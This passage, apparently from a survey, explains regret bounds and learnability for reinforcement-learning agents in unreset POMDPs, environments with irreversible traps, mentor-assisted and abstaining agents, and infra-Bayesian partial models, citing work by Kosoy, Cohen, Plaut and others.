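In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the states are hidden and the agent receives observations that depend on them. To compare two strategies fairly, the agent should start both from the same state, but it cannot see its state or reset the environment.

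*Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2005) gets around the lack of resets by having the agent act at random for a while. If every state can be reached from every other, random actions gradually erase the effect of where the agent started. For example, if one stretch of random actions halves the difference between any two starting points, ten stretches reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. The length of each stretch is also random, because otherwise an environment that alternates between two states would preserve a trace of the starting point forever.

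The agent alternates between testing all strategies that look back $t$ steps and using the best one, and it takes random actions for a stretch after every run. As $t$ grows, the share of time spent on these random actions falls roughly like $\log t/t$, and the agent's average reward tends to the best possible. Finite communicating POMDPs are therefore learnable. This broad class allows for memory, delayed effects and facts that the agent can only infer.

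However, the algorithm is slow. A second version needs a number of steps that does not depend directly on the number of hidden states but grows exponentially with the time the best strategy takes to approach its long-run average. With two actions, two observations and a strategy ten steps long, it needs about $10^{24}$ test runs, up to constants. The bound also includes the time that random actions take to erase the effect of the starting point, which can itself grow exponentially with the number of states. Even-Dar and colleagues think that no algorithm can do much better in general.

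Faster algorithms and lower regret require stronger assumptions. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives an algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial if the observations carry enough information about the hidden states. Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar obtain logarithmic regret when the agent knows how observations depend on states and has only finitely many candidate models of the rest of the environment.

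### From finite classes to infinite ones

A countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is, which extends these results to environments of every size at once. If the environments are listed as $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$, then for each $n$ some family of policies learns the first $n$ of them. At horizon $T$, the agent finds the largest $n \le T$ for which the corresponding policy keeps regret per round below $1/n$ in all of the first $n$ environments, and uses that policy. Any particular $n$ meets this condition once $T$ is large enough, so the chosen $n$ grows without limit. Every environment is therefore eventually among the first $n$, and from then on its regret per round is below $1/n$, which tends to zero.

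The class of all finite communicating POMDPs with rational probabilities is therefore learnable, whatever their number of states, but there is no longer a single rate for the whole class. Suppose the agent in the two-button pair may choose again every $D$ rounds. For each $D$, an agent with a long enough life tries a button, sees the result and loses at most $D$ rounds of reward. But if the class contains such a pair for every $D$, then for any horizon $T$ it contains a pair with $D>T$, and in one of those two environments the average regret is at least 1/2. Such a mistake doesn't prevent learnability, but it is a trap in practice because the agent's life ends before the mistake can be repaired.

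The first section showed that Bayes-optimal policies learn any countable learnable class if every member has positive prior weight, so a Bayes-optimal agent with some weight on each of these POMDPs would eventually do well in all of them. Nobody can run such an agent, because finding the exact Bayes-optimal policy is intractable even for a few small MDPs. Kosoy still regards the Bayesian standard as a test for practical algorithms. In a comment quoted in Byrnes's *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement-learning algorithm has vanishing average regret under some natural prior, and that deep reinforcement learning does too, although nobody can yet describe the prior or the rate. If that is right, such algorithms probably learn a much richer class than a list of small MDPs.

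### A learner that fails outside its class

All these guarantees assume that the true environment belongs to the class. When it does not, a policy with excellent regret bounds can fail completely, even at a trivial task.

Suppose action X always gives reward 1 and action Y always gives reward 0. The agent also sees a 0 or a 1 each round, and its hypothesis class contains only bandits. One possible policy plays Y as long as the observations follow the pattern 010101... and switches permanently to X after the first deviation.

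In a bandit, such a pattern soon breaks. If the observations after Y are fair coin tosses, the chance that the pattern has lasted $k$ rounds is $2^{-k}$. With discount factor $\gamma$, and rewards scaled so that the highest possible total is 1, the regret is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,2^{-k}=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma/2}.$$

For $\gamma=0.99$ this is about 0.02, and for $\gamma=0.999$ about 0.002. A biased coin can make this slightly worse, but in every bandit the policy loses at most about 2.2 rounds of reward on average. It therefore learns the whole class of bandits quickly. But in an environment that produces 010101..., it plays Y forever and earns nothing.

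A little noise in the environment would not necessarily help the agent. A similar policy can play Y as long as the sequence nearly always alternates, with the number of allowed exceptions growing like the square root of its length. In a bandit with random observations, neighbouring observations agree far too often for the policy to keep playing Y.

A two-state POMDP produces 010101..., so enlarging the class to all finite communicating POMDPs removes this particular flaw. A policy that learns this larger class can still have the same flaw with another sequence, such as 1110111001..., which has a 1 in every square-free position (one whose number is not divisible by any square larger than 1). This sequence never becomes periodic, and under every finite POMDP the probability that the observations keep matching it tends to zero. Playing Y for as long as they match therefore adds almost no regret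 within the class.

One could add the square-free sequence too, but a countable class would still leave out nearly all infinite sequences, because a single environment, with the agent's actions fixed, can give positive probability to only countably many of them. Most of the omitted sequences have no pattern, so omitting them matters little. Omitting sequences like the square-free one is a problem because they follow a simple rule that a real environment might also follow. Including every computable sequence would solve this, but a class that broad is far beyond any practical algorithm.

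A regret bound contains no information about how the agent was made. It is reasonable to object that nobody would build an agent with such a strange flaw and that training would be unlikely to produce one, but this objection relies on that information.

### False promises

A Bayes-optimal agent avoids the 010101 failure if it is certain that its actions do not affect its observations and at least one of its hypotheses gives every finite sequence nonzero probability. Such an agent never plays Y, because replacing Y with X raises its expected reward after any history.

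An agent is harder to protect if it thinks its actions might matter. Suppose that playing Y incurs a loss of 1, playing X incurs none, and each observation of a 1 adds a loss of 10. Suppose also that the agent's actions don't affect the observations. After some experiments the agent begins to suspect this, but then it notices that the observations spell out a message in Morse code: if it plays Y until round 1,000, 1,000 rounds of zeros will follow. The agent does so, but the zeros don't come, and a new message appears with the same promise for round 10,000.

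Whether the agent keeps complying depends on its prior. Let the prior contain, for each $n$, a hypothesis on which the messages continue until round $10^n$ and the last promise is true. If the other hypotheses make Morse code very unlikely, each new message leaves the agent at least half convinced. At round $t$ it then weighs a cost of 1 now against an expected benefit of 5 at about round $10t$, and it accepts as long as $5\gamma^{9t}>1$, which means until about

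$$t=\frac{\ln 5}{9(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9999$, the agent looks about 10,000 rounds ahead and wastes roughly the first 1,800. A longer horizon does not reduce the wasted share, which stays at about 18 per cent.

None of the agent's hypotheses contains a trap. Each promise concerns a fixed number of rounds, which matters less and less as the horizon grows, so the class is learnable and the agent learns it. The environment with the false messages is simply not a member. A prior based on simplicity might prevent this, because "do the opposite of what the message says" is about as simple as "obey the message". The results on selected bits in the previous section support this hope for pure prediction, but nobody has settled the matter for agents that act. (Infra-Bayesian laws change all three examples, though they do not remove every difficulty.)

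### Why the world is never on the list

The failures would matter little if the class could contain an exact description of our world, but the world's size is one obstacle to this. A room with 100 switches has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible states. An agent that took a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have taken about $4\times10^{26}$ steps, too few to visit each state once. The UCRL2 bound assumes many visits to each. The algorithm for hidden states does not count states, but it needs time exponential in the length of the strategy.

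Computing time is a more basic obstacle. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that an agent can approach Bayes-optimality only if it can find a good policy for each of its hypotheses, which usually requires simulating them. An agent cannot exactly simulate a world that contains its own computer (see the first section). Even with unlimited memory, an agent that predicted its own next action could make the prediction false by doing the opposite. The hypothesis classes that are feasible today, such as small MDPs and MDPs with linear features, are too limited to express sophisticated models of the world, and most do not favor simple hypotheses.

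A model need not be exact to be useful, and most successful models are not exact. However, an ordinary regret bound does not show how much regret an approximation adds.

### Paying for the distance from the class

*Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) answers this question for one kind of approximation. The agent describes each state and action pair by $d$ numbers, called features, and estimates its future reward as a weighted sum of them. It plans backwards, computing the value of each action as its immediate reward plus the best value available in the next state. Even if the later values are weighted sums of the features, the earlier ones may not be. The inherent Bellman error $\mathcal I$ is the largest error that one backward step can introduce when the agent uses the best available weights.

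With $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, and total rewards scaled to lie between $-1$ and 1, regret is at most about

$$H\,d\sqrt K+H\sqrt d\;\mathcal I\,K,$$

up to constants and logarithms. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning, and the second is a penalty in proportion to the error. With ten steps and 100 features, an error of 0.001 costs about 0.1 per episode, while an error of 0.01 costs about 1, at which point the bound is useless. Zanette and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the penalty across all such problems.

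This guarantee is better than none, but it is far from covering an agent in the world. The agent has to know $\mathcal I$ in advance, and no efficient method is known for the planning step. The error is also a maximum over all states and actions, so one badly described state-action pair can make the bound too weak to be useful. Finally, the agent starts afresh in each episode. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that most known regret bounds either exclude traps or rely on episodes, and that the episodic approach treats even fatal mistakes in training as acceptable.

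### Environments that change or fight back

Another approach drops the assumption that the environment follows fixed probabilities. In a mild version, the MDP changes a limited number of times. Jaksch and colleagues restart UCRL2 on a schedule and obtain regret that grows like $\ell^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, where $\ell$ is the number of stretches during which the MDP stays fixed. If changes occur at a steady rate, $\ell$ grows in proportion to $T$, so the bound becomes linear in $T$ and no longer guarantees that average regret vanishes.

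In the adversarial version of the bandit problem, rewards can follow any sequence, yet some algorithms have a regret of about $\sqrt{nT}$ compared with the best single action in hindsight. This guarantee rules out the 010101 and square-free failures, because always playing X earns $T$ on every sequence of observations. *Experts in a Markov Decision Process*, by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, extends the idea to MDPs whose rewards may change at every step. If the agent knows the transition probabilities and they stay the same, its regret grows like $\sqrt T$ compared with the best fixed rule from states to actions.

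The rewards must also not respond to what the agent does. If an opponent always puts the reward in whichever of two rooms the agent is not in, the agent earns nothing, while staying in the room that held the reward more often would have earned at least $T/2$. In a bandit the agent can protect itself by choosing at random after the opponent has committed, but here the opponent already knows which room the agent is in.

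Even where the adversarial guarantee holds, it can leave out rewards the agent missed through its own choices, because it compares the agent with other policies only on the rewards that occurred. If an agent ignored a true promise of 1,000 good rounds in return for some early sacrifice, it could still have no regret by this measure, since the good rounds never occurred.

Many cases lie between fixed probabilities and a free adversary. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) studies an adversary who picks a probability distribution for each question from a restricted set. The learner answers yes or no and then sees the correct answer. Suppose the task is to learn a threshold between 0 and 1. A free adversary can always ask about the midpoint of the interval where the threshold could still lie and declare the learner's answer wrong, so the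 learner errs every time even though some threshold fits all the answers. If the adversary may put at most ten times the uniform probability on any interval, this strategy eventually stops working. Once the remaining interval has shrunk to a width of 0.001, each question has at most a 1% chance of falling inside it.

Blanchard and Kpotufe characterise which restrictions on the adversary make learning possible. Roughly, learning is possible if the adversary cannot keep finding regions where the remaining candidates disagree and which it can hit with substantial probability. For linear classifiers, which include thresholds, one algorithm succeeds under every restriction that allows learning, without knowing which restriction applies. An agent could therefore benefit from a regularity in its environment without being told about it. So far the theory covers only classification, where the learner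 sees the correct answer whatever it guessed. Blanchard and Kpotufe leave to future work bandits and reinforcement learning, where an agent sees only the results of its own actions.

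## Environments where some mistakes cannot be undone

The best bounds in the previous section assume that an agent can recover from every mistake. A class that describes our world has to include traps, because people die, spacecraft burn up and species go extinct. But no class that contains both two-button environments is learnable, so researchers need some other way to exclude such pairs. Most of their proposals give the agent a way to learn about a danger without trying it.

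### What counts as a trap

Kosoy's paper on delegative reinforcement learning defines traps for finite MDPs. Let $Q_M(s,a,\gamma)$ be the highest discounted value, on a scale from 0 to 1, that an agent can still attain in the MDP $M$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The long-run value of the action is the limit for an agent that looks ever further ahead:

$$Q^0_M(s,a)=\lim_{\gamma\to1}Q_M(s,a,\gamma).$$

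An action is a trap if another action in the same state has a higher long-run value. Every state therefore has at least one action that is not a trap, and a decline that no action could prevent does not count as a trap. In the online discussion of Kosoy's 2018 agenda, a critic objected that excluding traps would exclude every world that obeys the second law of thermodynamics, since nothing in such a world can undo an increase in entropy. Kosoy answered that the heat death of the universe does not make any action a trap if it will happen whatever anyone does.

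In the limit, a temporary loss counts as harmless however long it lasts. Suppose an accident deprives an agent of reward for the next 1,000 rounds and does no other damage. The agent loses a share $1-\gamma^{1000}$ of its value, which is more than 99.9 per cent for $\gamma=0.99$, about 10 per cent for $\gamma=0.9999$ and 0.1 per cent for $\gamma=0.999999$. With a fixed discount factor, traps are therefore a matter of degree, and Kosoy counts an action as a trap if it loses a substantial fraction of the value.

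Whether an action is a trap also depends on whether uncertainty is modeled as the agent's ignorance or as chance in the environment. The two-button pair could be replaced with a single environment in which a hidden fair coin decides which button pays. An agent that gave the two original environments equal probability would make the same predictions here and expect the same reward of 1/2 per round. The best policy for the new environment also earns 1/2 per round on average, so the agent has no regret and neither button is a trap, although the agent is no safer than before.

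### Why thorough exploration ends in disaster

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that exploring to locate the traps goes wrong for any agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Such an agent eventually does as well as it still can from whatever situation it is in. Thompson sampling has a weak form of this property.

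The proof assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever. Suppose the agent tries some course of action $n$ times and then stops, although it keeps getting opportunities to try again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the next attempt, which brings maximum reward from then on. This environment is consistent with everything the agent has experienced. An agent that never makes the attempt would stay below the best attainable value there, so it is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to keep trying everything.

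If something the agent tries has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying it each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.00004. With probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or eventually has no further recognisable opportunities to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with ordinary powers in the real world always has some way to destroy itself.

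As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

The theorem does not specify when the disaster happens, and it might come after the agent has performed well for a long time. The result is still more troubling than the familiar fact that agents with low regret in communicating MDPs fall into traps elsewhere, because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret. The theorem does not apply to AIXI, which is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring once its prior makes the risk look too great. Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable, though it can also lead AIXI to avoid harmless actions. The argument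 also assumes that the agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, so it is a good reason to restrict the class of environments.

### An adviser who knows the dangers

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to an adviser. The adviser's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and the resulting state. People know a lot about what is dangerous but can seldom write it down formally, so showing an agent what to do may be easier.

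The agent starts with the rewards of the states and a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, each of which specifies the transition probabilities of a finite MDP and how the adviser behaves in it. Under each hypothesis the adviser must be "sane", meaning that the adviser never takes a trap and, in every state, has a probability of more than $\varepsilon$ of taking some action that is optimal for all sufficiently long horizons. This is a low standard of competence, because an adviser who acts at random meets it when there are no traps. An agent that always delegated could therefore have very high regret.

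The algorithm is a cautious version of Thompson sampling. Before taking an action recommended by the drawn hypothesis, the agent checks whether the adviser might take that action in the current state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe under all of them and the agent takes it; otherwise, the agent delegates. It updates its beliefs after every round and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$. If it discards the one it is following, it takes only safe actions, or delegates, until the next draw.

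In the two-button pair, a sane adviser always presses the button that gives reward. Each button is fatal under one of the hypotheses, so the agent delegates its first decision. It sees the adviser press the left button, rules out environment $R$, and never needs help again. Learning takes longer when the adviser is less decisive, but it works the same way. The agent delegates when the hypothesis it is following gives the adviser a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of taking some action and another hypothesis gives that action zero probability. If the adviser takes the action, the agent can rule out the other hypothesis, and if the adviser keeps avoiding it, the hypothesis the agent is following becomes less likely.

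For discount factors close enough to 1, and with regret as a share of the maximum possible reward, the bound under every hypothesis is

$$\mathrm{Reg}\le C\left(N^6\ln N\left(\tfrac1\varepsilon+A\right)(\tau+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $A$ is the number of actions, and $\tau$ is roughly the number of rounds of reward that a recoverable mistake can cost. Total regret therefore grows like the 3/4 power of the horizon. The typical number of delegations grows only like the 1/4 power, so an agent that looks 10,000 times further ahead asks for help about ten times as often. With ten hypotheses, four actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\tau=9$ and $C=1$, the guaranteed loss falls to 10 per cent at a horizon of about 3 trillion rounds.

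This is a regret bound for a class with traps, and the agent can end up performing much better than its adviser. However, the bound depends on the adviser being perfectly safe. If every hypothesis gave the adviser a one-in-a-million chance of taking some fatal action, the algorithm would class that action as safe and might take it. The list of hypotheses must also contain the truth about both the adviser and the world, and an exact model of a human adviser is about as hard to obtain as an exact model of anything else.

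Cohen and colleagues extend the idea to all computable environments, but with a weaker guarantee. Their agent, Mentee, has a prior over environments and another over its mentor's possible policies. The more it expects to learn by watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Both priors have finite entropy, so the agent has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of deferring tends to zero. If the agent looks a bounded distance ahead, its value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position.

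One experiment placed Mentee in a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that imposed a penalty of 30 per round forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. However, Mentee is safe only when it explores. When it acts on its own judgement, it can still cause a disaster it failed to foresee, and the guarantee then compares it with a mentor in the same position after the disaster.

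### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent in a world with few states can eventually ask about each one. A real agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so it has to judge whether what it learned in one state applies to another.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, start with an agent whose only aim is to survive. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. They show that in general an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable when catastrophe is impossible, both the regret and the rate of asking can tend to zero.

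An agent can survive without achieving anything else, so Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) turned to MDPs with rewards, irreversible changes and infinitely many states in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The agent is never reset and never sees its rewards, but before acting it can ask the mentor what to do in the current state. Its regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus its own when both start from the same state. If the mentor reaches heaven while the agent ends up in hell, the regret is about $T$.

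The central assumption is local generalisation. States are points in $n$-dimensional space, and the mentor's action in one state must have nearly the same effect as the mentor's action in a neighbouring state would have had. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $P(s,a)$ is the distribution of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, then for all states $s$ and $s'$

$$\left\|P(s,\pi^m(s))-P(s,\pi^m(s'))\right\|_{TV}\le L\,\|s-s'\|,$$

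where the left-hand side is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of states. For example, advice about a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray should also serve for a spot of 3.1 millimetres. Near a cliff edge, where one more step forward turns from harmless to fatal within a few centimetres, $L$ has to be large.

The theorem also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class with a finite VC dimension $d$. With two actions, this is the size of the largest set of states on which policies in the class can produce every combination of actions. The next state must also be unpredictable enough that no set of states is ever more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under some fixed reference distribution. Under these assumptions, one algorithm achieves

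$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=O\!\left(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T+\tfrac1\sigma\right)\right),$$

and the expected number of questions is

$$O\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d+\tfrac1\sigma+\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{diam}^n]\right)\right),$$

where $\mathrm{diam}$ is the greatest distance between two states that the agent visits. If an adversary can pick the states freely, the same bounds hold without the $1/\sigma$ terms, provided that $d$ is instead the Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. Running a separate copy of the learner for each action extends the result to more than two actions.

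The algorithm uses an ordinary learner to predict what the mentor would do. It follows the prediction if the mentor gave the same answer in an earlier state within $T^{-1/(n+1)}$ of the current one, counting only states where it asked because the situation was unfamiliar. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks at random now and then to keep training the learner.

With one dimension and 100 million rounds, the agent treats states within 0.0001 of each other as similar and asks the mentor at random in 1 per cent of rounds. Leaving aside the factors $L$ and $d\log T+1/\sigma$, it disagrees with the mentor in about 100 rounds. Each time, it takes an action that the mentor chose in a similar state, so the probabilities of the next state change by at most 0.0001. Over the whole run, its errors have about a 1 per cent chance of taking it somewhere that the mentor would not have gone. Even if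 that is a trap and the agent loses all its reward, the expected loss is only about 1 per cent of the reward.

The rate worsens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. By the same calculation, reducing the loss to 10 per cent takes 10,000 rounds in one dimension but $10^{22}$ in ten. Plaut and colleagues concede that in high dimensions their bounds are barely better than linear. Their agent's success is also measured against the mentor's. Kosoy's agent can surpass a mediocre adviser but needs one who never enters a trap. Plaut and colleagues' agent can have any mentor because it is guaranteed only to do about as well as that mentor, so it can follow the mentor into a trap without incurring regret.

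The agent also needs to measure exactly how similar two states are, which is difficult in practice. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports experiments on a related problem with the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and a trained agent collected it about 95 per cent of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent ask for help, but several standard methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random. The algorithm in the theorem would have the same problem if a change that mattered was small by its measure of distance.

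### Exploring outwards from a safe baseline

Some agents cannot ask for help but have a safe fallback. Most theory for this case assumes that the fallback exceeds the required performance by a known margin and that a single trial can lose no more than a known amount. Suppose the agent must average at least 0.5 per round, the fallback earns 0.6, and a trial earns 0 at worst. The agent can then explore in a sixth of its rounds and still meet this requirement. The method fails if a single trial can do unlimited harm.

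*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent whose mistakes can do unlimited harm. In each round, the agent sees an input, a point in $n$-dimensional space, and either abstains or commits to a policy from its training. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and teaches the agent nothing. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. Committing is worthwhile at the origin, which represents a perfectly familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The inputs are drawn independently from one unknown distribution.

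Caution is provably necessary, but sometimes not enough. If the average distance of inputs from the origin is infinite, any algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret for some reward function. If every input lies at distance $T$ from the origin, a single commitment may lose about $LT$ and abstaining throughout may forgo $T$, so no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$.

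Their algorithm always abstains at distances greater than about $\ln T$. It divides the region inside that radius into small cubes and commits in each cube until the evidence shows that committing there does harm. For long horizons, its expected regret per round is at most a constant times

$$\frac{(L+\sigma^2)(\ln T)^{n+1}}{T^{1/(n+2)}}+\bar\nu(\ln T),$$

where $\sigma^2$ now measures the noise in the rewards and $\bar\nu(\ln T)$ is the probability that an input lies at least $\ln T$ from the origin. For any fixed distribution of inputs this probability tends to zero as $T$ grows, so average regret does too.

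The radius of the agent's trusted region grows very slowly with the horizon, from about 14 for a million rounds to 28 for a trillion. It stays fixed during a run, so the agent does not venture further after good results near the edge. Liaw and Plaut suggest expanding the region after such results as an improvement. Leaving out constants and the last term, the bound in one dimension is worse than trivial at a million rounds and comes to 0.08 per round at a trillion. In ten dimensions, it is uninformative until $T$ reaches about $10^{390}$.

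Some evidence suggests that letting agents abstain makes them only slightly less helpful in practice. Plaut describes a test in which 12 language models could quit a task they judged too risky. Clear instructions on when to quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The test did not separate the effect of quitting from the effect of reminding the models about safety.

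The theorem doesn't cover traps in the strict sense, meaning those the agent can never escape, which Liaw and Plaut leave to future work. In their model, any given loss becomes tolerable once the horizon is long enough, as with the accident that lost the agent 1,000 rounds.

### Can thinking replace trial and error?

Humanity as a whole has had no mentor and, in many of its decisions, no safe baseline. A theory meant to cover humans has to explain how they have avoided disaster so far. Kosoy suggested in 2018 that the environment is favourable, because it is hard for one person or a small group to ruin everything, and large numbers of people rarely try the same untested thing at once. History would then resemble learning in episodes, with each human life as one episode. Kosoy also pointed out that billions of years of evolution had never produced a gene that wiped out all life. This is weaker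 evidence than it looks, because anyone able to examine the record must live in a world where life survived.

Kosoy made the idea more precise by imagining a sequence of increasingly powerful learners $A_0, A_1, A_2,\dots$, which might begin with evolution and continue through humanity to individual people and perhaps to AI. The first learner falls into traps at a small rate $\epsilon_0$ and runs for a time $T_0$ short enough that $\epsilon_0T_0$ is much less than 1. For example, with one fatal mistake per million rounds, it could explore for 10,000 rounds at a risk of about 1 per cent. The next learner starts with everything observed so far, and that knowledge keeps its rate small too, so it can safely explore the next layer of reality. The same holds for each later learner.

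The critic replied that people avoid traps by thinking. People did not learn to avoid nuclear war through repeated nuclear wars, and action against CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required scientific and political knowledge that no individual could have worked out in a lifetime. The critic also found little reassurance in the survival of life as a whole, since most species have gone extinct.

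Kosoy answered that "learning" meant only that the agent does not know its environment at the start, whatever goes on inside the agent. People inherit what earlier generations discovered, which is how they already knew that nuclear war was a bad idea. Governments acted on CFCs only after some damage was apparent, and no small group could have used CFCs to destroy humanity, so CFCs are a poor test of whether people can handle a danger they must get right the first time. Kosoy's reply is convincing on CFCs, where people noticed the damage to the ozone layer in time, but an all-out nuclear war might come without any such warning.

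The critic then asked what would happen if an agent gave a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial, say because it would eliminate other destructive technologies. An agent using Thompson sampling would have a 5 per cent chance of starting a war each time it drew a hypothesis, and a better than even chance of having started one after 14 draws. Kosoy expected a suitable algorithm to discard such a hypothesis before acting on it. The delegative algorithm does something similar when a hypothesis falls below its threshold, and its check with the adviser gives further protection. Kosoy had only a sketch of how this might work without an adviser.

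The sketch was an "optimistic" prior. It starts from an unbiased prior $\xi_0$ and lowers the weight of each environment in which the agent would do badly:

$$\xi(\mu)\propto\xi_0(\mu)\,e^{-\beta\,\mathrm{Reg}_\mu(\pi_\xi)}.$$

Here $\pi_\xi$ is a slightly randomised version of the Bayes-optimal policy for $\xi$ itself, regret runs from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the degree of optimism. In the two-button case with $\beta=5$, an agent that presses the left button has a regret of nearly 1 in environment $R$, so $R$ loses almost all its weight and pressing left appears optimal. Pressing the right button would appear optimal by the same reasoning, so the agent can become confident in either choice without any information about which button gives the reward.

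The critic considered this a hack, because the agent would assume that things turn out well without any account of why. The critic preferred to start from known features of the world. Physical laws are the same everywhere and act locally, most effects of an action soon dissipate, and small systems often behave like large ones, so a city can serve as a model of a nation. Kosoy accepted most of this list and thought much of it amounted to the condition that the environment is effectively reversible for humanity as a whole, as long as nobody disturbs it too much. Kosoy also suggested studying environments whose behaviour follows analytic functions, since anyone who knows such a function exactly in one region can work out its values everywhere. An agent could then learn about distant dangers from safe experiments nearby. This is the most promising of the suggestions because it shows where the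 agent could get the information it needs, though finding the best policy in such environments is usually infeasible.

They disagreed more deeply about what to ask of an agent. The critic thought asymptotic optimality makes sense for bounded tasks but not for steering a civilisation, where an agent should maximise expected utility under a good prior. The critic also argued against ruling out either button, since either might be the right one. Kosoy replied that the relevant limit is in the discount factor, not in time, so an agent cannot meet the standard by wasting its chances and then doing its best with what is left. Kosoy also objected that a good average does not explain success in this world, and that even approximate Bayes-optimality seemed computationally feasible only for certain learnable classes. Kosoy added that some optimism has worked well in the past. Early experimenters with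 electricity and chemistry could not have proved that their work would not destroy the world, and they had few other ways to make progress.

The critic is right about decisions that come only once, because a regret bound cannot help an agent choose between two buttons it cannot tell apart. But a good prior cannot help either unless earlier evidence favours one button, and Kosoy wanted to formalise the conditions under which such evidence arrives in time.

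Kosoy conceded that the attempt to define "favourable" environments might be circular. Suppose an environment is favourable if some basic policy can explore it without falling into traps. For any learnable class, the learning algorithm itself can serve as the basic policy, so every environment in the class counts as favourable. The definition is informative only if the basic policy is limited in some way, such as in its computing power, and Kosoy did not work out such a limit. The more appealing idea, that the agent always learns about a danger before facing it, has a similar problem. It describes the agent's whole prior rather than any single environment, and Kosoy was not sure that it assumed anything more than that the prior is learnable.

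## Partial descriptions of the environment

Most of the guarantees described so far require a complete description of the true environment, which no agent in the physical world can have. But an agent can know many true things about its world. For example, someone who knows that a stove burns anyone who touches it can use this fact without knowing tomorrow's weather.

Infra-Bayesianism builds hypotheses from such facts. Each hypothesis is a law that fixes some regularities and leaves everything else open, so a true hypothesis can be short even though a full description of the world would be long. The idea began in forecasting, with Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017). The paper replaced exact hypotheses about the source of a sequence with convex sets of probability distributions, and showed how to make forecasts that come to agree with any such set that correctly describes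 the source. Kosoy and Appel later extended the approach to agents that act. In the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy traced the concepts of infra-Bayesianism to the theory of imprecise probability, which had been used mostly by decision theorists and economists.

### Agents without a true hypothesis

Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) gives a simple example of the problem. An agent watches coin tosses and assumes that the coin has some fixed bias. If it starts by treating every bias as equally likely, then after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses it gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. When heads and tails alternate, this probability approaches 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best prediction possible with a fixed bias.

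Now suppose the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on. The agent's prediction never converges. At the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just been coming up. The next run is twice as long, and that side never appears in it.

A learner may not need to be able to compute the truth. A commenter on Gelb's essay imagined a learner that has to identify one of two functions on networks of points. One function gives the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no links. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can tell them apart with a single question. For $n$ points that are all linked, the first function gives $n$ and the second gives 1. A reply accepted the example but called such cases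 contrived. It is very unlikely that anyone could write down a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

### Laws and what they guarantee

For each situation and action, a law specifies which probability distributions over the next observation are allowed. Suppose an agent can take action X or action Y and then observes 1, 2 or 3. One possible law is that after X, observation 1 has a probability between 17 and 31 per cent, and that after Y, observations 2 and 3 are equally likely. Everything else is left open, so after Y, observation 1 could have any probability from 0 to 1.

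The allowed distributions form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed. Including these mixtures never makes the worst case worse, because the expected reward under a mixture always lies between the expected rewards under its two parts.

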